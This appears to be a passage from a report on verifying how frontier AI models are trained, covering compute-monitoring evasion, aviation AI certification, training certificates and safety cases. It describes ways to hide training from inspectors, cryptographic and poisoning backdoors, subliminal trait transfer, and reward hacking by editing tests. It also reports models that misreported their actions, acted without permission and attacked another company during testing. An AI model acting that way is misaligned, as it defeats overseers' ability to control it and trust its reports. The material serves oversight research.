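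In theory, this would fill the biggest gap in Shavit's scheme, because the monitor would be present for every operation. But both sides would have to believe that the chips coming out of the factory match the published design. Cankaya doubts that rival states ever could. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits, and the change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have also spent three decades trying to build electronics that two nuclear powers would both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

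New AI hardware also has lead times of years, according to Cankaya, who wants a system that the parties could deploy in weeks or months. Older chips would remain in use for years after the new ones went on sale. FlexHEG therefore seems a poor basis for an agreement that has to start soon, but a reasonable long-term investment for one meant to last.

### Many small sites and missing chips

Inspectors can find a frontier data centre from its size and power use. A company could avoid detection by spreading a training run over many small sites that exchange data over the internet. In DiLoCo, a family of methods for doing this, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of updates. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of how their weights changed, average them and continue training.

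Rahman simulated a training run spread across multiple sites under harsh conditions. No site had more computing power than 16 H100s, the level at which the strictest published proposal would require registration. The sites had ordinary 100-megabit connections, and the run could last at most two years.

| Training operations, after losses from distribution | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Operations a well-planned central run would need for an equally good model |
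|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1) | 625 | 31,250 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 75,296 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman concludes that a developer could evade the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations with $31 million of hardware, and California's of 10²⁶ with $3.8 billion. The last column makes the second result less alarming, because a central run a fifth of the size could match the model that the $3.8 billion run produces. Small sites have little memory, so a developer who spreads training across them has to train a model that is too small on far too much data. A company that breaks the law presumably wants a good model, and on these figures distributing the training is a cheap way to get one up to about 10²⁵ operations and a very expensive way beyond that. Better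 algorithms could change this, and Rahman describes the simulator's extrapolations as typically pessimistic about how well distributed training will work at larger scales.

Scattering the chips defeats satellite images, power monitoring and any network tap that covers only large data centres. It doesn't defeat Shavit's inspections, which sample chips from a register, because a registered chip is equally likely to be picked wherever it is. To avoid those inspections, the evader has to obtain chips without anyone recording where they went. Shavit thinks tracking is feasible because production of the best chips is concentrated. But 544 chips are about 0.005% of a world stock of 10 million, so even excellent records could miss them. Hundreds of thousands of chips had also been sold by 2023, many without the security features that Shavit's scheme needs, and governments may be unable to locate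 some of them.

Rahman recommends whistleblower schemes and forensic accounting alongside chip tracking, and would require registration above a certain amount of memory as well as computing power. The memory rule targets older chips like NVIDIA's A100, which are slow but have enough memory for a small site to hold a large model. None of this would stop small runs, so a realistic aim is to keep the largest undetectable run well below the frontier.

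### Reinforcement learning that looks like inference

A rule that permits inference and forbids training is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because a model trained this way spends much of its time answering prompts. A company could generate the answers in a monitored data centre, as if for customers, and send them to hidden chips that compute the updates. Every answer would pass a replay check, because the declared model did produce it.

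The hidden chips might need to do only a small share of the computation. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating it, so if the company trained on every answer, the hidden chips would do three quarters of the work. If it trained on only the best answer in a hundred, they would do about 3%. The monitored data centre would do the rest by generating the answers, which would not be recognised as part of training.

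The company has to get the improved weights back into the monitored data centre before the model can generate better answers. Cankaya and colleagues' design records incoming traffic but doesn't limit what someone could hide in it, and a LoRA update is small enough to hide fairly easily. In MIRI's design, the owner would have to commit to every checkpoint and get each model approved before using it, even internally. Re-running a sample of replies would then show whether the approved weights had produced them. To detect secret reinforcement learning, a verifier therefore has to check which weights are producing the replies, as well as whether the chips are being used for training.

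### The secrets that inspection exposes

Developers and governments will resist any inspection that could reveal their weights, data or methods. Shavit would let owners take out storage drives and send the chips to a neutral site, so that inspectors never enter the data centre. With network taps, the verifier receives only hashes, but someone eventually has to examine the data behind some of them. In MIRI's design, one of the computers that examine this data belongs to the verifier.

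Limiting how fast information can leave protects a model's weights much better than it protects ideas. At a thousand bits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. Cankaya therefore wants almost no leakage from the checking room, where even a few bits could matter. A malicious computer there could still leak one bit each time it deliberately failed, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate. The room could be as small as three server racks, which are far easier to guard than a whole data centre.

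Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the verifier's computer, and MIRI's design includes them as a second option in case they become efficient enough. A national regulator can more simply send inspectors who are legally bound to secrecy to read the records on site.

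## Certificates that human auditors issue for training processes

Several schemes rely on human auditors to check how a developer trained a model, and two are in regular use. Fairly Trained certifies that the developer of a generative model had permission to use its training data. Auditors also certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Aviation has the most detailed requirements for how a company trains a model, but in late 2026 both the European rules and the matching industry standard were still drafts.

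### An early catalogue for narrow models

*Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit catalogue for machine learning that the Austrian testing company TÜV Austria published in March 2021. The catalogue covers software security, functional requirements, data quality, data protection and ethics. It applies only to low-risk uses of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. A program that spots scratched parts in a factory would probably qualify.

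Winter and colleagues blame many failures on inexperienced developers, who may, for example, report a model's score on its own training data. Another pitfall they list comes from copying rare examples to balance a dataset. Suppose a factory has 10,000 photographs of parts, and only 100 show scratches. The developer makes ten copies of each of those 100, then randomly assigns 80% of all the photographs to training and 20% to testing. Almost every scratched part in the test set now has a copy in the training set, so the model can score well by memorizing photographs. Retesting the model on the same test set would not reveal the mistake, but an auditor who reads the data-preparation code could find it in minutes.

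In a later proposal, the training process can fail an audit by itself. *Towards Certification of Machine Learning-Based Distributed Systems Behavior* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying the data, the training process and the finished model separately. Its example is a malware detector that has to resist attackers who disguise their programs. The auditor searches the training set for poisoned samples and finds none, then checks the training code and the checkpoints for two techniques that make a model harder to fool. The developer used only one, so the detector fails on process even though its data passed. The auditor can reach a clear verdict only because someone decided in advance which techniques a robust detector needs.

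### Why aviation's software rules do not fit

Aircraft software normally has to meet DO-178C, a standard that both European and American regulators accept. Engineers must trace every requirement to code and every line of code to a requirement, which shows that the program does what it should and contains no unrequired code.

Neural networks don't allow this, because their behaviour depends at least as much on their weights as on their code. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* with a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. No particular weight in that network corresponds to a requirement such as "detect a small aircraft two kilometres away".

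A second safeguard, measuring test coverage, does not work for neural networks. Engineers check that their tests have run every part of a program, since untested code may do something unexpected. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. Engineers can therefore reach 100% coverage with a single test and learn almost nothing from it.

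### What learning assurance requires

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, calls its alternative learning assurance. The applicant has to show, with a level of confidence that suits the risk, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model meets its requirements on new inputs. EASA's March 2024 guidance sets out dozens of objectives, which come down to roughly these steps:

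1. The applicant defines the conditions in which the model has to work, such as ranges of weather and lighting, and how well it has to perform.
2. It collects and labels data that covers those conditions, and divides the data into independent sets for training, for tuning and for the final test.
3. It trains the model and examines how much the result depends on chance, for example on the random starting weights or on a few mislabelled examples.
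4. It freezes the weights and tests the model on ordinary cases, rare cases, bad conditions and inputs from outside the defined conditions.
5. It converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer and shows that the conversion has not harmed it.
6. It keeps every version of the data, model and tools, so that engineers can trace how they produced a given model and produce it again.

The first step lets an auditor judge whether there is enough data. EASA suggests splitting each condition into intervals and counting the examples in every combination of intervals. Four conditions with ten intervals each give 10,000 combinations, but ten conditions give ten billion, far too many to fill with examples. For the performance of the trained model, EASA asks applicants to cover every pair of conditions. Ten conditions make 45 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 4,500 combinations to test. EASA accepts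 that judging completeness still takes a lot of expert work.

Applicants also have to quantify how much worse the model might do on new inputs. In the simplest case, a model that makes no mistakes on n independent test images has an error rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 10,000 images, that is 3 in 10,000. The figure is valid only if the developer kept the test images out of training and they resemble what the aircraft will encounter in service.

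Test data is easier to keep out of training in aviation than it was with the benchmark in the running example. Gariel and colleagues want test images to come from separate flights, ideally flown by an independent party. If that party flies after the developer has committed to the weights, nobody needs to search the training data for the test images, because they didn't exist when training ended.

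EASA leaves all this work to the applicant and mostly reviews the results. Because the applicant must be able to reproduce the model, an auditor could in principle ask to see a training run repeated. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment. An applicant who wants credit for a dependable training process must also get the training tools approved. Otherwise, the applicant's argument depends mainly on tests of the frozen model.

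The FAA, the American regulator, is more sceptical about process evidence. It worries that the draft industry standard puts too much emphasis on development and too little on evaluating the model that will fly. It expects applicants to measure properties of that model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. EASA (2026), by contrast, told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it. The two positions are compatible, since the FAA also lists data coverage among the things to show, and neither regulator would accept training records without tests.

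### How far aviation approval has got

Aviation grades equipment by how serious a failure would be, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. The draft industry standard, ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, covers only supervised models that don't learn in service, and goes no higher than level C. EASA has set the same upper limit for now.

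The FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed on what evidence would be acceptable for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes. Collins chose a level D function, where the pilot can ignore a bad suggestion. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, think the project shows that existing procedures can handle machine learning.

A more demanding case is PilotEye, a level C system from the avionics company Daedalean that detects other aircraft. According to AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025), European and American officials had made several week-long visits to the company and completed two of four audits. Daedalean expected certification by the end of 2025. In October 2025, the pilots' association AOPA reported that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. EASA's AI programme manager thought a traffic detection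 system might be approved early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. It is unclear whether that happened.

The documents are also behind schedule. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a progress report from the two bodies writing the standard, gave a publication target of June 2026. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025 but had not responded to the public comments by September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. Until then, EASA can use its guidance to set special conditions for individual projects.

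Reinforcement learning is further behind. EASA added it to its proposed guidance in June 2026, and EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis by mid-2027 of what the standard would need in order to cover it.

### Certifying permission to use the data

Fairly Trained's certification is much narrower and covers only whether the developer had the right to train on its data. Ed Newton-Rex founded the non-profit in January 2024, after resigning from Stability AI because the company argued that training on copyrighted work without permission was fair use.

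Fairly Trained's Licensed Model certificate is for generative models. Developers can use training data that they own, that is in the public domain, that is under a suitable open licence, or that rights holders supplied under a contract for training. Applicants explain in writing where their data came from and on what terms, how they check that suppliers hold the rights, and how they record which data went into which model. Fairly Trained reviews the answers before certifying the model. Most of the first certificate holders made music generators. In 2024, Fairly Trained also certified KL3M, a language model that the company 273 Ventures trained largely on legal and financial documents.

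A person reading contracts can find problems that a cryptographic proof would miss. For example, a music library's licence might allow streaming but not training, or the library might never have asked its composers for permission. But the reviewer relies on the developer's description and doesn't repeat any of the training. A developer that left a scraped collection out of its application could still get the certificate.

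Human review would work better with technical records, much as Duddu and colleagues propose for data quality. Reviewers could approve a dataset, and a record made during training could then show that the developer used that dataset and added nothing to it.

### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. The organisation sets policies, assigns responsibility for them, assesses risks and effects on the public, and corrects what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, including several for acquiring data, checking its quality and recording its origin. The organisation chooses which controls apply and must justify any it leaves out.

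An accredited certification company usually carries out the audit in two stages. Its auditors first read the policies and procedures, then check whether staff follow them by interviewing people and sampling records. They might pick one model and ask for its risk assessment, the source of a dataset, and the name of whoever approved the release. They don't repeat the training or inspect the weights.

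Like partial replay, this kind of sampling can find widespread failings but easily misses a single event. If one of a company's 200 training runs broke a rule, an auditor who checks the records of five has a 2.5% chance of picking it. Even then, the auditor would notice the lapse only if it had left a trace in the records.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate describes a company's procedures, and a certified company can still make mistakes in a training run. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025 and later accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought to the training signal. The standard requires a company to find and correct such lapses but can't guarantee that none will occur, so this lapse doesn't show that the auditors did a poor job. A customer who wants to know whether a lapse affected a particular model needs that model's training records.

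### Retraining and false statements

In aviation, a retrained model counts as a different model and needs new evidence. If a developer adds 5,000 photographs of snow and trains again, its records about the older photographs remain valid, but the developer must repeat the tests of the model because any of the weights may have changed. Even if an applicant only moves an unchanged model to a different computer, it must work out which objectives it has to meet again. The FAA plans to start with models whose weights stay fixed after approval, because a model that kept learning in flight would soon differ from the one the FAA had approved.

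A claim about permission depends only on the data. A developer could retrain repeatedly on the same licensed music without making the claim false, but adding a single scraped album would. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate stays valid through any amount of retraining, as long as the company keeps following its procedures. It typically lasts three years, with shorter audits each year. Customers could easily misread the certificate, since one issued in January may be displayed beside a model that didn't exist until June.

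The consequences of lying also differ. Aviation regulators can withdraw an approval and ground the aircraft, and a company may face prosecution. In 2021, the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA after two of its pilots misled the regulator about a flight-control system on the 737 MAX. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Fairly Trained and the companies that audit against ISO/IEC 42001 are private bodies, so on their own they can only withdraw the certificate. Customers could sue over a false claim, and consumer-protection agencies could treat it as deceptive advertising.

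Someone has to discover the lie first. Investigators examine every serious aircraft accident, and EASA wants AI systems to record data that would help them. Even so, the deception over the 737 MAX came to light only after two crashes. A false statement about a music generator's training data triggers no accident investigation, so it may stay hidden until an employee reports it or a court orders the company to hand over its records.

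### What general-purpose models lack

Aviation's method works because the model has one fixed job. A camera can produce too many images to test them all, but engineers can describe what matters about the view from a cockpit with a short list of conditions, such as visibility and the angle of the sun. They can measure how well their data and tests cover that list. Nobody has a comparable list of what people might ask a chatbot to do, so an auditor can't say what share of its uses the tests have covered.

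Aviation engineers can also write down the right answer for each picture, because it either shows another aircraft or doesn't, and the requirements specify how often the model may be wrong. Many requests to a general-purpose model have no single right answer, and a requirement such as "be helpful" doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. Developers can still state narrow requirements that an auditor can check, such as a rule that no grader may see the chain of thought.

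Traceability is easier to achieve. The Olmo 3 team published data and code for each stage of training, so a developer could keep the same records privately for an auditor. Explaining why each part of the data is there would be much harder. An aviation company can say it added 5,000 photographs of snow because it had too few, but the developer of a language model can rarely connect one web page among billions to a requirement. Frontier developers also depend heavily on reinforcement learning, which the draft aviation standard doesn't cover.

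Auditors of general-purpose models could adopt some of aviation's practices now, such as fixed versions of every dataset, test questions written after training ends, and a written analysis of which evidence each update invalidates. They could also certify such a model for one narrow task. If an airline used a chatbot only to sort maintenance reports into twenty categories, its engineers could define the inputs, label the right answers and measure the error rate. The certificate would cover that task and that version of the model.

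## What a verified process shows about the model

A training certificate can establish that a developer trained a model as declared. An auditor who wants to conclude that the model behaves acceptably also needs to know that models trained this way do so. Suppose an auditor is 99.9% sure that a certificate is true, but thinks the declared kind of training leaves a model free of some dangerous habit only 90% of the time. The auditor can then be about 90% sure that this model is free of the habit, and being certain that the certificate is true would raise that confidence by less than 0.1 percentage points.

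The certificate still matters, partly because the auditor learns from it which kind of training to reason about, and partly because some faults don't show up in the finished model.

### Why tests of the model are not enough

A single successful test is enough to show that a model can do something. Showing that a model lacks a hidden objective is much harder. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides its objective during every test produces the same test record as a model that never had one.

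Suppose a tester initially puts the chance that a model has a hidden objective at 1%. If such a model would pass every test, then passing 3,000 tests leaves the chance at 1%. If it would fail one test in a thousand on average, passing all 3,000 reduces the chance to about 0.05%. The tester doesn't know which case is closer to the truth, and running more tests of the same kind would do little to settle this.

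Backdoors cause a similar problem even if the model isn't deceptive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers, so nobody can test them all.

Seth and Sankarapu limit their claim to the absence of dangerous hidden properties, and accept that tests are often adequate for measuring bias or a narrow capability. Tests also catch plenty of misbehaviour that a model doesn't conceal perfectly. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. A perfect certificate for the model's training would not have revealed either fault.

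Access to training records can make a search for hidden objectives much more effective. Seth and Sankarapu cite a game in which several teams looked for an objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The teams with the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not.

### A backdoor that nobody can find in the weights

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. This result is a more rigorous reason to want evidence about training.

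One way to plant a backdoor uses a digital signature. In a classifier that decides on loan applications, for example, the trainer could add a routine that reads the last few digits of the numbers on the form as a signature of everything else on it, and approves the loan if the signature is valid. Only the trainer has the signing key, so someone who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. This works with any classifier, but an inspector who can read the whole model might notice the routine.

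Another construction holds up even if the inspector has the weights and the training data. It applies to models that learn from random features. Such a model first passes each input x through many fixed functions of the form

φ(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b))

where g and b are random. Training only decides how much weight to give each function in the final answer. The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector s and draws every g so that g·s is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to an input then moves every angle by half a turn, plus some whole turns. Each cosine changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer. Telling these values of g from honest random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

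The stronger result covers only supervised classifiers trained by particular methods, and nobody has proved anything similar for large language models when training changes every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues write that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, meaning that no efficient test can detect all of them. Many backdoors are much easier to find. Those that attackers plant through poisoned data do not use such cryptography, a distinction that gives *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) its title.

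In the stronger construction, the trainer uses the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and controls only the random numbers. A certificate that covered only the data and code would therefore be true of the backdoored model, and a verifier who checked whether the random weights looked random would accept them. To rule out this backdoor, the certificate has to show that the weights came from a standard generator with a publicly drawn seed, which also keeps a developer from picking a favourable run. This evidence about the training process can exclude a fault that no inspection of the finished model would reveal.

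### Honest training on poisoned data

A completely honest developer can also produce a model with a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added documents that began like ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. A model that learned the backdoor would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

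Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to poison a model of any size they tried, while 100 were not reliably enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up less than two millionths of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. When Souly and colleagues poisoned models during fine-tuning, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

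If the documents in the running example average 1,000 tokens, the declared dataset holds 100 million documents. If 250 of those were poisoned, an auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document.

Producing gibberish is a simple, fairly harmless behaviour, which the researchers chose partly because it is easy to measure. Their results don't establish that 250 documents would be enough to make a model write insecure code on command, or that the number stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. It is also unclear how many such backdoors would survive a released model's post-training.

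A certificate is more useful after someone discovers the backdoor. The certificate's record of the training batches would show when the model was trained on the poisoned documents, and the dataset's hash would identify other models trained on the same files.

### Traits hidden in harmless data

A thorough review of the data might find documents full of gibberish. But Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up a trait from data in which neither people nor automated filters can detect anything wrong.

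Researchers told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything other than numbers and simple punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

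In a more worrying version, the teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of a set of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Its output is the number a + b, and b alone sets the strength of its preference for owls. Teacher and student both start with a = 0 and b = 0. The teacher's b is then raised to 1, so it outputs 1, and the student is trained to match that output. The student's squared error, (a + b − 1)², falls equally fast whichever weight rises, so training raises both until each is 0.5. The student's output now matches the teacher's exactly, and its preference for owls is half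 as strong as the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues prove more generally that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher.

The main limit on the effect is that it mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Some traits also didn't pass between smaller open models that shared a base. The tasks were artificial too, since few developers train a model on lists of numbers. But developers often train a new model on the outputs of another version built from the same base, which is when the effect occurs. Redwood Research worries that misalignment could spread this way to models trained partly on an earlier model's outputs.

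A lineage claim would record the relevant ancestry if it listed both the models used to produce the data and their base models. OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines recommend something similar. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, developers should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so that they can undo its influence. But if nobody has noticed that the teacher model is misaligned, an accurate record of its contribution won't reveal the problem.

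### Rewards that teach the wrong thing

In reinforcement learning, a developer can follow the declared procedure exactly and still teach the model to cheat if the reward is flawed. Suppose a model attempts hard programming tasks. In 1% of attempts it writes a correct program, and in 5% it edits the tests so that a wrong program passes. The grader only runs the tests, so it gives both full marks. If the developer trains the model on the attempts with full marks, five out of six training examples will show it cheating.

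OpenAI recommends that developers tune graders to penalise such exploits. If the tuned grader catches nine tenths of the edited tests, cheating earns full marks in 0.5% of attempts. A third of the rewarded attempts still involve cheating, and all of those use tricks that the grader can't detect. Further training might therefore make the model cheat less often but in ways that are harder to detect.

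A certificate would confirm that the declared grader produced these scores and that the declared optimizer used them, but it wouldn't show that the grader was any good. If the certificate comes with a complete log, though, an auditor who knows what the task was supposed to teach and reads 20 of the rewarded attempts will almost certainly find several examples of cheating.

### Comparing the model before and after

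A developer can measure how a stage of training changed a model's behaviour by running the same tests on the checkpoints from before and after it. The certificate shows that these checkpoints come from either side of the declared training. Without it, a developer could use an unusually badly behaved old model as the "before" checkpoint to make the training look beneficial.

Detecting a small change in a model's behaviour takes a lot of testing. If a stage of training doubles how often a model cheats, from 0.1% of attempts to 0.2%, the developer has to test the checkpoints before and after that stage on about 23,500 attempts each to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. If the model recognises the tests and behaves well during them, they can miss the change completely.

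Researchers can't tell from a clear change alone which part of the training caused it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, describes the experiments that OpenAI's guidelines call for after serious incidents. These either remove a suspected cause and repeat the training, or sample the model's behaviour again under altered conditions. OpenAI also reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant when studying its accidental grading of the chain of thought. A complete training record makes such experiments more convincing because it lets researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same.

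Comparisons can also look inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu propose this for claims that an outsider can test, such as a claim that a model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Besides the refusal rate, the developer would supply:

- a linear probe, which adds up the model's internal values with fixed weights and uses the total to predict whether a prompt asks for such help
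- an activation-patching result, which shows that refusals become rarer when researchers replace or disable certain internal values
- a comparison showing that the mechanism behind the refusals appeared during safety training and wasn't there after pre-training

A verifier would reproduce all three in a trusted execution environment, using thresholds set in advance, and would publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. One threshold is that the probe must rank a relevant example above an irrelevant one at least 95% of the time.

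Seth and Sankarapu cite a test in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high for everyday use. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 100 deceptive ones, and a probe this good would flag nearly all of them along with about 10,000 honest ones. Researchers also train and test probes on known examples of deception, so a probe may not recognise an unfamiliar kind.

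Seth and Sankarapu take seriously the objection that a probe can give repeatable results without measuring the mechanism that matters. They ask for three kinds of evidence because faking all three at once should be harder. A developer could still train a model to satisfy the probe, but a training certificate with a complete record of rewards can show that the developer never used the probe's output as a training signal.

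The proposal is also hard to scale. Seth and Sankarapu think verifiers could already run the probes and smaller patching experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They call full patching aspirational for models with at least 405 billion parameters, because current secure environments can't run such models without a prohibitive slowdown. Comparing a model before and after training requires access to the base model, which companies are reluctant to share.

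### Safety cases for frontier training

A safety case can connect evidence about training with evidence about behaviour. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments that a developer might make: that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. Training records bear mainly on whether the system can be trusted. They can also partly support a claim of inability, for example by showing that the developer removed certain dangerous material from the data, though the model may have learned the same facts elsewhere.

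In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues apply the idea to decisions about developing a system as well as deploying it. OpenAI had a practical reason to do the same in August 2026. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

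In its September guidelines, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring, and a training certificate could support some of the claims much better than others.

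| What the safety case should show | What a certificate could support | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and people reviewed the data and repaired tasks that reward cheating | Which versions of the data and tasks the run used | Whether the reviewers found the faults |
| Graders penalise attempts to exploit a task | Which grader scored each attempt, and what score reached the update | Which exploits the graders miss |
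| Graders don't see the chain of thought | The whole claim, given a complete log of the graders' inputs | Whether the chain of thought reflects what the model is doing |
| The model doesn't recognise tests too often | Which checkpoints the developer tested, and whether training went on afterwards | The test results and the choice of threshold |
| The model can't escape from its sandbox | Which software the sandbox ran, if hardware attests to it | Repeated attempts to break out |
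| Monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and an unanswered alert pauses the run | When updates stopped and restarted | How much misbehaviour the monitors miss |

The certificate is most useful for alignment training, where many of the claims are about data and rewards. But OpenAI says that during training it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring, because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Alignment becomes more important once the model is in wider use. A certificate would therefore help more with deciding whether to release a model than with deciding whether to let a risky training run continue.

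Containment and monitoring depend on what happens outside the training computation. Under the guidelines, developers should attack their own sandboxes, using checkpoints from frontier runs to look for weaknesses. The Indian Express adds that these tests should include every service the model could reach, such as a store of saved web pages. In August, OpenAI was aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and Help Net Security put the computation needed for monitoring at about 20% of that used to run the monitored models. A certificate could record that a run paused after an alert, but only tests with planted misbehaviour would show how often the monitors fail to raise one.

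OpenAI also wants people to challenge the safety case. Bu says that a colleague from outside the team that wrote the case would draft a dissent report, describing any flaws they found and giving their own estimate of the risk. The head of safety, the chief scientist, and either the head of research or a vice-president would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run. Auditors would need enough access to check the case's claims. If someone later found a flaw that might invalidate the case, the company would begin a planned pause of all affected runs. Certificates could speed up this pause by identifying which runs had used a faulty component.

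### Criticism of the safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think most work on frontier safety cases has borrowed the name from safety engineering without enough of the method. Engineers normally start a safety case when development begins and keep revising it until they retire the system. A frontier safety case tends to be an argument, made at release, that a model is safe because tests haven't found anything seriously wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly mainly because its designers made careful decisions throughout development, and that passing the final tests is only part of what makes it safe.

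This criticism supports using more process evidence, but it also suggests how developers could misuse a certificate. Feakins and colleagues object to a published safety case in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Supporting the claim that a model is safe with only a training certificate would repeat this mistake. The developer would also have to explain why training of that kind makes the dangerous behaviour unlikely, and which of the failures described above it has ruled out.

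OpenAI's guidelines address part of the criticism by requiring an argument before a run continues, not just before release. But they cover only reinforcement learning. Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting safety cases by stage, because decisions made at one stage affect the risks at another. For example, a backdoor introduced through the pre-training data could survive a reinforcement-learning run that met every guideline.

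They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes paperwork that confirms a decision the company has already made. OpenAI's dissent report and vetoes should reduce that danger, although the people with vetoes all work for the company. Zvi calls the guidelines a good list to aim for, but doubts that meeting every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model abandoned it for strategic reasons.

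Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that engineers yet know how to apply their methods to advanced AI. A safety case starts by drawing a boundary around the system, and risks outside it may never be examined. Subliminal learning shows how hard that boundary is to draw. A developer might sensibly include a model's data, code and rewards but overlook that some of the data came from a model with the same starting weights.

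## Training certificates in audits, laws and agreements on frontier models

The main laws on frontier models depend on how much computation a developer used for training, but none of them requires the developer to prove the figure. In Europe, a regulator who doubts the figure can demand documents, while new state laws in the United States mostly rely on the company's own figure.

| Law | Training fact at issue | Who checks it | Dates |
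|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Operations used; where the data came from and how the developer selected it | The European Commission's AI Office | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Whether training took more than 10²⁶ operations | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | A new state office, if it asks; the Attorney General can sue | In force from 1 January 2027 |
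| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus any promises about training in the developer's safety framework | An independent auditor, every year | In force from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
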